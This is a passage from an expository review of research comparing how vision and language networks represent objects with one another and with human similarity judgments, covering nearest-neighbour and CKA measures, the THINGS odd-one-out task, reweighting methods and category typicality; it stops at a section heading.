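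To separate the two, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores exact distances. A *minimum spanning tree* is the shortest set of links that connects all the items without forming a loop. For two birds and two tools, it would typically link the birds to each other, the tools to each other, and one bird to one tool. They counted the links that two networks' trees had in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language networks scored above chance, and the scores generally rose with model size.

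They then gave less credit for a shared link if its length differed between the networks. Under a moderately strict version of this rule, the tree score fell to 35% of its original value and the nearest-neighbour score to 39%. The stricter the rule, the less either score rose with size. You and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree about which items are related, both locally and globally, but agree much less about the distances between them.

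The global part of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the tree score mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 1. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. If such a link were missing, adding it and removing a longer one from the resulting loop would shorten the tree. These links make up at least half of every tree, and in the image-text comparisons they made up about 88% of the links that both trees contained. The two networks also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number rises with model size.

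Shi and colleagues also questioned the evidence against global convergence. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer because it depends on how many directions a layer effectively uses. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold, even if the best match is in another layer. For example, suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.10, while a large one has a best score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.33, so the large model appears less similar to the vision network after calibration. Its higher threshold may come from a layer other than the one that produced its best score.

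For four families of language models, the table shows the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA score over layers, averaged over the vision networks. A value of 1 means every larger model scored higher, and −1 means every larger model scored lower.

| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
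| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the score, but preserved it in Pythia, where the score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through the networks or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families.

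This does not establish global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. The results, including the near-neighbour trend that had survived calibration, could also depend on whether researchers cut off extreme values before comparing networks, as Huh and colleagues had done. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for BLOOMZ, the trend at the middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the nearest-neighbour score.

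### Where the dispute stands

Both sides accept that image and text networks share many more neighbours than chance would produce, at least among the nearest 1%, and that the agreement is far from complete. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* finds that an image network and a text network trained separately can agree more than the two parts of a system trained to match images with text. But the separately trained pair still agrees much less than two networks that take the same type of input.

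The dispute over the large-pool result is mainly about interpretation. Shi and colleagues repeated the test with up to 16,384 photographs and also found that the image-text score fell sharply when *k* was fixed, but it was nearly stable when *k* was a fixed share of the pool. They attribute at least part of the fall to the change of scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it in a larger pool. Koepke and colleagues say much the same, but they think two networks have the same representation only if the networks agree at every scale. Huh and colleagues had set a lower standard when they chose a score that ignores exact distances.

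Researchers have not settled whether the overall arrangement becomes more alike as networks improve. Shi and colleagues tested whether image and text networks rank all distances in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them, which would lower CKA without affecting neighbours. Allowing for such stretching, beyond a simple change of scale and offset, explained almost none of the remaining difference. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues for a closer match, in which language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. A rotation preserves every distance, so an exact match of this kind would cover the whole arrangement, but the paper compares the models in a different space from the ordinary representations in which the other studies found a gap.

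## Comparing vision networks with human similarity judgments

Networks could closely match one another in which things they treat as alike and still differ from people. Researchers test for this by giving people and networks the same pictures and comparing their similarity judgments.

### The odd-one-out task

In the *odd-one-out task*, a person looks at three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two, which leaves the most similar pair. This avoids a problem with numerical ratings, since one person's 5 out of 7 may be another's 3. The choice is easy for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people could reasonably disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra.

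Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object assembled by the psychologist Martin Hebart and his colleagues. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) report 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments of these objects from 12,340 people. The objects form about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so people have judged fewer than one in 200. Each kind of object corresponds to a concrete English noun. We can therefore learn more from these data about how people relate categories that already have names than about how they form categories.

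Random guessing matches a person's answer one time in three. No model can reach 100%, because people disagree. If 60% of people pick the candelabra, 30% the knife and 10% the table, a model does best by always predicting the candelabra, which is right 60% of the time. Hebart's group collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets and estimated that the highest achievable score, called the *noise ceiling*, is 67.2%, give or take a percentage point. A network that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

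We compute a network's answer to a triplet from the cosine similarities of its representations. Suppose a toy network represents each picture with two numbers, one for green, leafy textures and one for animal shapes. A lizard is (3, 2), a fern is (4, 1) and a dog is (1, 3). The right-hand column shows the effect of tripling the second number.

| Pair | Odd one out if this pair is closest | Similarity | Similarity after tripling |
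|---|---|---|---|
| lizard, fern | dog | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| lizard, dog | fern | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| fern, dog | lizard | 0.54 | 0.68 |

At first, the lizard and the fern are the most similar pair for the network, so its odd one out is the dog. Most people would presumably pick the fern, as the network does once animal shape is given more weight.

### Better classifiers are hardly more human-like

In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) gave THINGS triplets to more than 70 vision networks. The networks agreed with people on 37% to 54% of triplets. A network's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs barely predicted its agreement with people (*r* = 0.099). AlexNet, an early deep network, classified 57% of the photographs correctly and agreed with people on 50% of triplets. One of the larger CLIP networks classified 84% correctly but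 agreed with people on only 47% of triplets.

The format of the task doesn't explain this. When the researchers built triplets with two pictures from one broad class and one from another, so that the class labels determined the answer, models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be better at finding the odd one out (a correlation of 0.70).

The networks differed in many ways at once, so comparisons in which only one thing changed are more informative. Networks with different designs but the same training objective scored about the same. NASNet-L scored 51.7% and the much smaller MobileNet-V2 scored 50.7%, although their ImageNet accuracies were 81% and 75%. The number of connections also made no difference. But when only the objective (the quantity that training minimizes) changed, the scores of one design, ResNet-50, ranged from 46% to 53%. The best version had learned to classify by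 cosine similarity, which may have given it an advantage in a test that also uses cosines.

Self-supervised networks that learned both to match views of the same photograph and to separate views of different photographs scored 47% to 48%. Two others that learned mainly by matching scored 42%, even though they were better classifiers. The general pattern also held in two experiments in which people arranged pictures on a screen, placing similar ones close together.

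These results are evidence against the idea that networks sort things more like humans as they become more capable, at least for capability measured by ImageNet accuracy. They don't rule out that networks are converging on the same near neighbours, because random triplets seldom test near neighbours.

### What a learned reweighting shows

Tripling one number in the toy network is a simple case of a linear reweighting, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained such a reweighting for each network. For a triplet *i*, *j*, *k*, they turned the three similarities into a probability that *k* is the odd one out,

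P(*k*) = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)]

and adjusted the weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. They then tested the result on objects that had not appeared in the training triplets.

Scores rose to between 48% and 61.5%. AlexNet gained only 3 points, to 54%, while the CLIP network rose from 47% to 61%. All the networks trained on very large collections of captioned or labelled pictures scored between 60% and 61.5%. The captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures but gave similar scores, so more data of the same sort seems unlikely to close the remaining gap. A model fitted directly to people's judgments reached about 64%.

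By Watanabe's theorem, any judgment of similarity needs a weighting of properties. The CLIP network evidently represented most of the properties that people use but weighted them differently, and the human judgments supplied the missing weights. The higher score is therefore evidence that the network represented the properties needed for human categories, but not that it combined them as people do. Properties related to animals and food were easy to recover, while those related to sport or royalty were much harder, especially in networks trained only on ImageNet.

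The weights learned on THINGS also worked for other pictures and other tasks. In the follow-up study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, these weights raised the CLIP network's correlation with three other sets of human judgments from 0.26–0.36 to 0.64–0.73. This makes it less likely that the agreement on THINGS came only from the method's flexibility, a reasonable concern because reweighting 768 numbers involves nearly 590,000 weights.

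The follow-up also showed that the THINGS score depends little on fine structure. After the ordinary reweighting, only 12% of ImageNet test photographs kept the same nearest neighbour, compared with 76% after a modified version that penalized changes to local structure. Yet both versions scored 60% on THINGS, so a high score is mainly evidence of agreement about broad groups. When the network learned classes from five examples each, the ordinary version cut its average accuracy from 68% to 48%, while the modified version raised it to 70%.

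### Which properties count

A score also doesn't show why a network chose one picture over another. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons by treating VGG-16, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, as another participant. They computed its answers to 20 million triplets and fitted a model to them that rates each picture on a limited set of properties. They fitted the same kind of model to the 4.7 million human judgments.

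The method produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from the network and which from people, then labeled each one as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "related to food"), or a mixture. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, while the network relied much more on visual and mixed ones.

The network's and people's similarity tables correlated at 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions at up to 0.80. Even well-matched dimensions could differ in content. One looked like "animal" for both the network and people, but the network gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh, perhaps because photographs of animals often include them. In a sizeable share of triplets, the network and people made the same choice using different dimensions, so an odd-one-out score can overstate how far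 two systems use the same categories.

VGG-16 dates from 2014, so the result might have been specific to that network. Mahner and colleagues had the experts rate dimensions from four more networks, and in all of them visual and mixed dimensions made up a larger share than in people. CLIP's visual bias was smaller than VGG-16's, but training on captions had not removed it.

People who compare three pictures at leisure can think about what the objects are for, so the contrast may not be between networks and human vision. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely mainly on visual properties when they simply recognize an object. If so, the networks would resemble one part of human vision but not match the judgments people make afterwards.

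### Broad and subtle differences

Muttenthaler and colleagues, who reported the network that placed lizards near plants and fruits, scored three kinds of judgment separately using a dataset called *Levels*. They also tried to correct the networks' errors with a method called AligNet. They first reweighted one large network to fit the THINGS judgments, which brought its score to 61.7%. They then used this "teacher" to judge a great many triplets of ImageNet photographs and trained other networks on the results.

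The table gives the range of scores across networks. The last column is how often people agreed with one another.

| Judgment | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad differences between categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Subtle differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between classes | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Some networks matched people at class boundaries from the start, as expected, since they had learned to separate classes. They did worst on broad differences, where the weakest network was barely better than guessing. Networks are scored against the majority's answer, which individuals often don't give, so a network's score can be higher than the rate at which people agree with one another.

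Networks trained in different ways also arranged the pictures quite differently from one another, but their arrangements became much more alike after AligNet training. This fits poorly with the idea that networks converge on a single overall arrangement by themselves, since here human judgments, passed on through the teacher, made the networks more alike.

AligNet also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. On broad comparisons, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The networks also became better at learning a class from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons. These tests mixed bird species, which biologists recognize, with classes such as kinds of place, so the gain may only mean that human similarities help a network learn human classes, not that the human arrangement reflects real divisions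 among things.

### Do human categories form convex regions?

These data can also be used to test Gärdenfors's proposal that natural concepts occupy convex regions. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, used 27 broad THINGS categories, such as food and furniture. They linked each picture to its ten nearest neighbours in a network's space. For any two pictures in one category, they found the shortest path along these links and measured the share of it that stayed within the category. A score of 100% means no path leaves the category.

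In the first half of the layers of six transformer networks, convexity and odd-one-out accuracy rose together from layer to layer. Reweighting the last layer to fit human judgments raised accuracy by 14 points on average and convexity by 3, so closer agreement with people seems to make human categories slightly more convex in the network.

The reverse did not hold. Further training to classify ImageNet photographs raised convexity in the last layer by an average of 27 points, but raised accuracy by less than 1 point. In the larger version of a network called BEiT, convexity rose from 20% to 72% while accuracy fell from 37.0% to 36.3%. Convexity is at best a weak sign that a network sorts things as people do, because a network can group each category into a compact region and still arrange the regions in a way people would find strange, with fruit beside vehicles and far from vegetables.

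### Newer models

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models, including 23 closed commercial ones that take images and answer in words. They scored the models against the most common human choice in each THINGS triplet. The ceiling on that measure is 86%, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Ten of the commercial models did better than CLIP, the best of the 15 ordinary vision networks. None of the seven small open models that also answer in words did better than chance.

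This is the best evidence so far that some recent systems have moved closer to human judgments, although the uncertainty ranges for individual models overlap. It is weaker evidence about how they represent pictures, because a model that answers in words can draw on what people have written about dogs and candelabras. The THINGS judgments are also public, so a company's training data may include them. On Levels, two slightly older commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision networks and clearly worse than networks trained with AligNet.

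How closely the models resembled people also depended on the task. DINOv2 was the best of the vision networks at judging which coloured marks on a chart look alike, but it was only average on objects. CLIP was the best on objects and unremarkable on colours. In a test with silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models named the objects more accurately than people did. Only four of those 34 were as consistent with people in which silhouettes they got wrong as people are with one another, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the four.

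A different test is whether people can understand the features a network uses. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) extracted features from six vision transformers and showed people examples of what activated each feature. In one experiment, participants clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture. In another, they described the feature in words.

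The clicking score, where 50 is chance, was 86 for a transformer trained on labels. Four more recent networks of about the same size scored lower. DINOv3 and CLIP scored 80, while DINOv2 and SigLIP (trained on captions, like CLIP) scored 71. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them.

Networks that agreed more with people on THINGS tended to have more understandable features (ρ = 0.84), but neither agreement on fine distinctions nor performance on standard vision tasks predicted understandability. The THINGS result could easily be a coincidence, since there were only six networks and many correlations. The four newer networks' lower scores for understandability are more reliable because they are based on thousands of responses. These scores suggest that a network can become more capable by using features that are natural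 for the data but not for humans.

### Similar in what respect?

Goodman would have objected to these comparisons, because he argued in a 1972 essay that calling two things similar means little without saying in what respect. At an airport, a bystander may group suitcases by colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner. The psychologist Amos Tversky added in 1977 that similarity judgments change with context and can be asymmetric. For example, an ellipse may seem more like a circle than a circle seems like an ellipse. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce this asymmetry, and the odd-one-out task cannot detect it.

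The third picture in a triplet affects which similarities stand out, so the task measures the similarity of two objects by how often people pair them across many different third pictures. The comparison is fair because the network is given the same triplets. But the similarity scores depend partly on which pictures are in the collection. If THINGS contained mostly animals, people would attend more to differences among animals, and a different network might score highest.

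Another psychologist, Robert Nosofsky, showed in 1986 that a geometric model can fit human judgments well if the weights of its dimensions change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to networks. In one example, the triplet is a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When the context is a picture of a deer, the human choice is the canoe, and a model with weights set by the context picture also picks the canoe.

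The table shows agreement with people on such triplets.

| Network | Original similarities | One fixed reweighting | Weights set by context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT (trained on labels) | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

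Context added 7 to 10 points in every case, but the way Born and colleagues built the triplets may exaggerate its effect. In the original experiment, people saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Each triplet combined those two with one of the rejected pictures, which counted as the odd one out. A model given the central picture could therefore do well by picking whichever of the three is least like it, without comparing the three with one another.

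*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) collected about a million human votes on which of three pictures differs most in a specified respect, such as colour, pose or background. Even the strongest models tested, which accept both pictures and text, often disagreed with people. The mismatch persists when the question specifies the respect, so it is not due only to networks and people attending to different ones.

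### Whose judgments?

Some disagreement among people may reflect stable differences in how they group objects, but the noise ceiling counts all of it as noise. Suppose two-thirds of people always group objects by use and one-third always by appearance. On triplets where the two principles conflict, the ceiling would be 67%, even though nobody is ever unsure. A network that grouped objects by appearance would score 33% on those triplets, despite agreeing perfectly with a third of the population. Such differences are hard to distinguish from individual inconsistency in the THINGS data, because the average participant judged only about 380 triplets.

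There is some evidence that people differ systematically in their similarity judgments. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) describes models that were built to predict people's brain responses to pictures and then tuned to similarity judgments. Models tuned to each person reproduced the pattern of which people make similar judgments, with a correlation of 0.77, though the tuning was partly meant to achieve this. Models tuned to the whole group matched people's judgments better than untuned ones did, but showed no significant correlation with that pattern (ρ = −0.10).

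## Comparing language models with human concepts

Every object in THINGS has a name, so researchers can also give the odd-one-out task to a language model, even one trained only on text. They can ask the model for judgments, as they would ask a person, or calculate the judgments from the distances between its internal representations, as most studies of vision networks do.

The two methods can disagree, because a model may represent a property without using it in its answers. It may also give more human-like answers than its distances would predict, because it can reason in writing first. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tested Qwen3-VL, a family of models that accept pictures and text, on 453,642 THINGS triplets. When the largest of three models had to name the odd one out immediately, it agreed with people on 37% of triplets,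 barely better than guessing. When it reasoned in words first, it agreed on 55%. The two smaller models improved from about 41% to about 53%. A low score can therefore reflect how the researchers asked the question.

Reading representations is difficult partly because a model with 80 layers has 80 representations of every word, most of which depend on the surrounding text. The word "bat" alone could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Companies also don't publish the inner workings of their leading commercial models, so researchers can read representations only in open models.

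### Asking for judgments

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used the first method in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments about the 1,854 THINGS objects from a language model, which worked from descriptions, and a multimodal model, which also accepts pictures. They then fitted the kind of model that Mahner and colleagues used for VGG-16. This produced 66 dimensions that people could interpret, and the objects clustered by meaning much as they do in human judgments. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gives "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern" as examples of the dimensions. The multimodal models matched people's choices better, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025).

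Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts differ from human ones but share fundamental similarities with them. People can interpret the dimensions, but this is weak evidence of similarity because the fitting method gives each object a high value on only a few dimensions, which makes any system's judgments easier to interpret. The method also produced dimensions that experts could label for VGG-16. Agreement between the models' judgments and people's is better evidence.

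This study tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are now very old. Athreya and Malladi found that some newer commercial models came closer to human choices than the best ordinary vision networks did. But newer models are not always better. E and colleagues found that, on a smaller set of triplets, a model from the previous Qwen generation agreed with people 57% of the time when it reasoned before answering, slightly more often than any of the three newer models.

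E and colleagues also trained the Qwen3-VL models on human choices, along with written explanations based on the property that had probably decided each choice. This raised the models' agreement with people to about 57%, against a ceiling of 69%. Simply telling the smallest model which property mattered lowered its score from 53% to 49%, so attending to the wrong property does not fully explain its errors.

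### Concepts from next-word prediction

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, examined the representations of LLaMA3-70B, an open model trained only to predict the next word. To avoid ambiguous words such as "bat", they gave the model definitions and had it supply the word. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should lead to "moon". After 24 examples of the task, the model produced exactly the right word for 89% of the THINGS definitions. The researchers used the model's internal state just before it produced the word as its representation of the concept.

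Distances between these representations predicted 52.4% of human odd-one-out choices, a little over halfway from chance to the noise ceiling of 67.7%. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed representation, scored 43.5%. The language model's score is near the top of the range for vision networks before reweighting, even though people judged photographs and the model was given only definitions.

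The model did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the dimensions of human judgments from the model's representations, the largest gaps were in dimensions related to colour, followed by texture and shape. This fits the rather coarse map of colours that Abdou and colleagues found in BERT. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compare the model to people blind from birth, who learn about colour largely by inference and whose knowledge of it differs markedly from sighted people's.

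Broad categories were much easier to recover. When the researchers assigned each object to the category with the closest typical member, the result matched the human label 91% of the time. The representations also contained a good deal of fine structure. In 52 tests, such as ranking animals by speed, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. The weakest result was for ranking clothes by age.

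Xu, Zhang and colleagues also compared 67 language models. Those that arranged the objects more like LLaMA3-70B were better at supplying the right words (ρ = 0.87) and at general tests of understanding and reasoning (ρ = 0.83). The researchers connect this with the Platonic representation hypothesis. But LLaMA3-70B was a strong model, and the same correlations would appear if weaker models were noisier versions of it. The researchers warn that a model might not use these representations when it writes ordinary text, so a human-like arrangement inside the model doesn't guarantee that it uses concepts as humans do.

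### Sensory and non-sensory features

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked how much a model can learn from text about things people know, such as how a flower smells and how it feels to pick one. They had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales and compared the ratings with those of people. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, had no direct connection with the senses. Six concerned the senses, and five concerned movements of parts of the body, such as the hands or torso.

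The researchers first measured how well one person's ratings correlated with another's, then checked whether a model's ratings correlated less well with a person's. The table shows how often they found no evidence of a weaker correlation.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

Only GPT-4 had any sensory or movement successes. GPT-3.5, PaLM and the first Gemini had none. One explanation from Xu, Peng and colleagues is that people seldom describe movements in writing, perhaps because everyone already knows how to make them. All four models are now old, and newer ones may not have the same weaknesses, since GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5.

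It is less clear whether learning from images helps. GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, and its improvement over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to vision in human ratings. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between scales, but only 26% when Gemini was compared with the text-only PaLM. GPT-4 probably also differed from GPT-3.5 in size and training text, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the images.

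*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found no such benefit when 77 open models were asked which objects were most alike. Models that had also learned from images were slightly less human-like after other differences were accounted for, but the sample included few of them. These results don't necessarily conflict, because learning from images could improve a model's ratings of how visual a thing is without changing whether it rates a banjo as more like a lion or a car.

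### Typicality

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. Typicality is therefore a good test of whether a model organizes the members of a category as people do, because a model could group every bird correctly and still represent penguins as the most typical birds.

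Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitized the data from Rosch's experiments and from a 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. The combined set has 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is. The researchers compared these ratings with the representations of more than 40 models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

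As a test of the models' categories, a standard procedure called *k-means* divided the items into as many groups as people had used. It looks for groups whose members lie close to the group's centre, without using the human labels. The match with the human groups was scored on an index that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The average across models, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55. BERT, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

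The models recover human categories well above chance, but far from perfectly. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results probably inflates the scores somewhat. The main text also gives an average of about 0.45 for the input layer, which is inconsistent with the detailed results in the appendix, where most values are below 0.15.

Shani and colleagues tested typicality by measuring how similar each item's representation was to that of its category's name. A model matches human judgments if "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The table shows the correlations for the 552 items of Rosch's 1975 study, both in the input layer and in the layer that best recovered the categories. Word2Vec and FastText have only one representation per word.

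| Model | Input layer | Best layer for categories |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| CLIP (text part) | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.11 | 0.08 |

These correlations are weak, and weakest for the large models that generate text. The layers that separated categories best also tended to be worse at capturing typicality. Shani and colleagues conclude that models recover the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure.

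This conclusion may depend on the method used to read the representations. The cosine similarity between "penguin" and "bird" reflects everything the model represents about the two words, including how common they are and what sort of text they appear in. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that the model's ordering of items within a category matched people's much better when they gave it definitions and tested one property at a time, such as speed or size. These properties differ from typicality, but people presumably rely on them when they judge a penguin to be an unusual bird. The models may therefore contain much of the relevant information even if they don't place typical birds closest to "bird".

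Human typicality ratings don't always follow scientific classification. Rosch's data include the bat as an atypical bird, although it is a mammal, and rate squash as a less typical fruit than an orange, although both are botanically fruits. A model that reproduced these ratings perfectly would have learned something natural for humans, but it would still fail Quine's test, which requires categories to follow a mature science.

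### Compression and meaning

The main claim of Shani and colleagues is that models and people make different trade-offs between compression and meaning. Calling something "a bird" is shorter than describing the individual animal, but it leaves out what distinguishes a robin from a penguin. Larger categories save more information and lose more detail. The researchers give every way of grouping items a cost:

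L = I(X; C) + β × D

I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. With *n* items in groups of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, it equals

log₂ *n* − (1/*n*) Σ *nᵢ* log₂ *nᵢ*

D measures lost detail as the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its group, and β sets how much that loss counts. A lower L means a better trade-off.

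Suppose a toy model represents a robin as (4, 1), a sparrow as (3, 1), a hammer as (1, 3) and a saw as (1, 4). With β = 1, the costs are as follows.

| Grouping | Bits | Loss of detail (D) | Total cost (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 3.375 | 3.375 |
| Birds and tools | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin with hammer, sparrow with saw | 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Each item alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Separating birds from tools gives the lowest score, but this result depends on scale. Doubling every number in the representations quadruples D, and the birds-and-tools grouping then scores 2, the same as leaving every item ungrouped.

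Shani and colleagues used *k*-means to divide each model's representations into various numbers of groups, and calculated L for these groups and for the human categories. The models' groups always had a lower L, and the human categories were more varied internally. The researchers conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning.

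The comparison favours the models because it measures distances for the human categories in the model's space, where *k*-means is designed to find groups with a small D. With the same number of groups, almost any grouping from elsewhere would have a larger D. The number of bits is also highest when all groups are the same size, so psychologists raise it for the human categories when they list about as many birds as vegetables. *K*-means would probably also beat the named human categories in a space built from people's own similarity judgments, where the result couldn't reflect a difference between people and models. The result shows that human categories are not the tightest groups in a model's space, but it is weak evidence about how people and models compress information in general.

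Even if the difference is real, the human scheme need not be worse, because the formula doesn't measure how useful a category is. Furniture, for instance, includes things of very different shapes and materials, but someone furnishing a flat has good reason to group them. Shani and colleagues suggest that human categories help people generalize flexibly and reason about causes. They also found no significant correlation between L and scores on a broad test of knowledge among 13 models (*r* = −0.20).

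The original version of this trade-off, the *information bottleneck*, measures loss by how much a category reveals about another variable that matters to the user. Shani and colleagues had no such variable for their items, so they used distance from the group's centre instead. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues had earlier applied the original version to colour names and found that human languages come close to the best possible trade-off. Human categories can therefore look wasteful or efficient depending on how loss is measured.

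### What makes a language model more human-like?

Studdiford and colleagues studied 77 open models in the broadest attempt to find out what makes some language models more human-like than others. They chose 128 THINGS objects and asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" They used each model's answers to build a map of the objects. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled each map to fit one built from human judgments, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

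Training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a good fit. Larger models also did better (*r* = 0.45), but once the researchers considered all the factors together, the width of a model's layers mattered more than its total size. They got broadly similar results with 213 words for emotions. The study is correlational, and the researchers say that establishing causes would require training models that differ in only one respect.

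Instruction training may affect comparisons based on a model's answers more than comparisons based on its internal representations. Studdiford and colleagues asked the models questions because nobody knows which part of each model to compare with human concepts, and because putting similar questions to people and models seems fairer. But a model without instruction training may be bad at answering questions, in which case the map built from its answers would be poor even if its internal representations were very human-like. Shani and colleagues, who read representations directly, found no advantage for larger models in English, but did find one when they translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian.

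Among the open models, more capable ones tended to match the human map more closely, with a correlation of 0.74 for one broad set of reasoning tasks. However, some of them fitted it better than GPT-5.4, a much more capable commercial model, and FastText did notably well despite being far smaller than any of the language models. These exceptions suggest that ability alone isn't enough to produce a close match. Much of the human arrangement of common objects seems to be recoverable from fairly simple statistics about which words occur together.

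*Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, November 2026) compared human judgments of similarity with those of *embedding models*, which search engines use to find texts or pictures with similar meanings. The study showed 115 people two pairs of words or pictures at a time and asked which pair was more alike. Seven text-only models matched people's choices in 57% to 69% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Five models that handle both text and pictures matched 52% to 57% overall, and some fell below 50% when both pairs consisted of words.

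Li, Groos and Bent describe this as only partial agreement with human judgment, but people hardly agreed with one another either. When exactly two people had judged the same comparison, they gave the same answer 53% of the time. The researchers had paired the words at random, so participants often had to decide which of two pairs of unrelated words was more closely related. Failing to predict such choices is not much of a flaw in a model, and it is weak evidence about whether the model groups robins with sparrows.

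## How much of the likeness comes from human labels and language

Networks may seem to group things as humans do because people write the labels and captions, take the photographs and choose the test items. If so, a network that groups spaniels with terriers has mostly recovered decisions people already made. Its agreement with people would then be weak evidence that the group stands out to a learner without such help.

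### Where human choices enter

Labels are the most obvious way for a network to pick up human categories. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. A network trained to classify ImageNet photographs therefore learns to separate things that English speakers already separate, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Training on labels mainly teaches the network to tell classes apart, but training on captions can also teach it to represent dogs as similar to cats, because words for similar things tend to appear in similar sentences.

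Human choices still shape the photographs in a training set when the labels and captions are removed. People photograph what interests them, usually with the object near the middle of the picture. ImageNet's creators also found their photographs by searching the web for the name of each class. A self-supervised network trained on ImageNet never receives those names, but it learns from pictures that people used the names to find.

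People also chose the test items. Every object in THINGS has an English name, so a network's score would not show whether it grouped unnamed things, such as strips of peeling bark, in a way that people would find bizarre.

### Matching objects without their names

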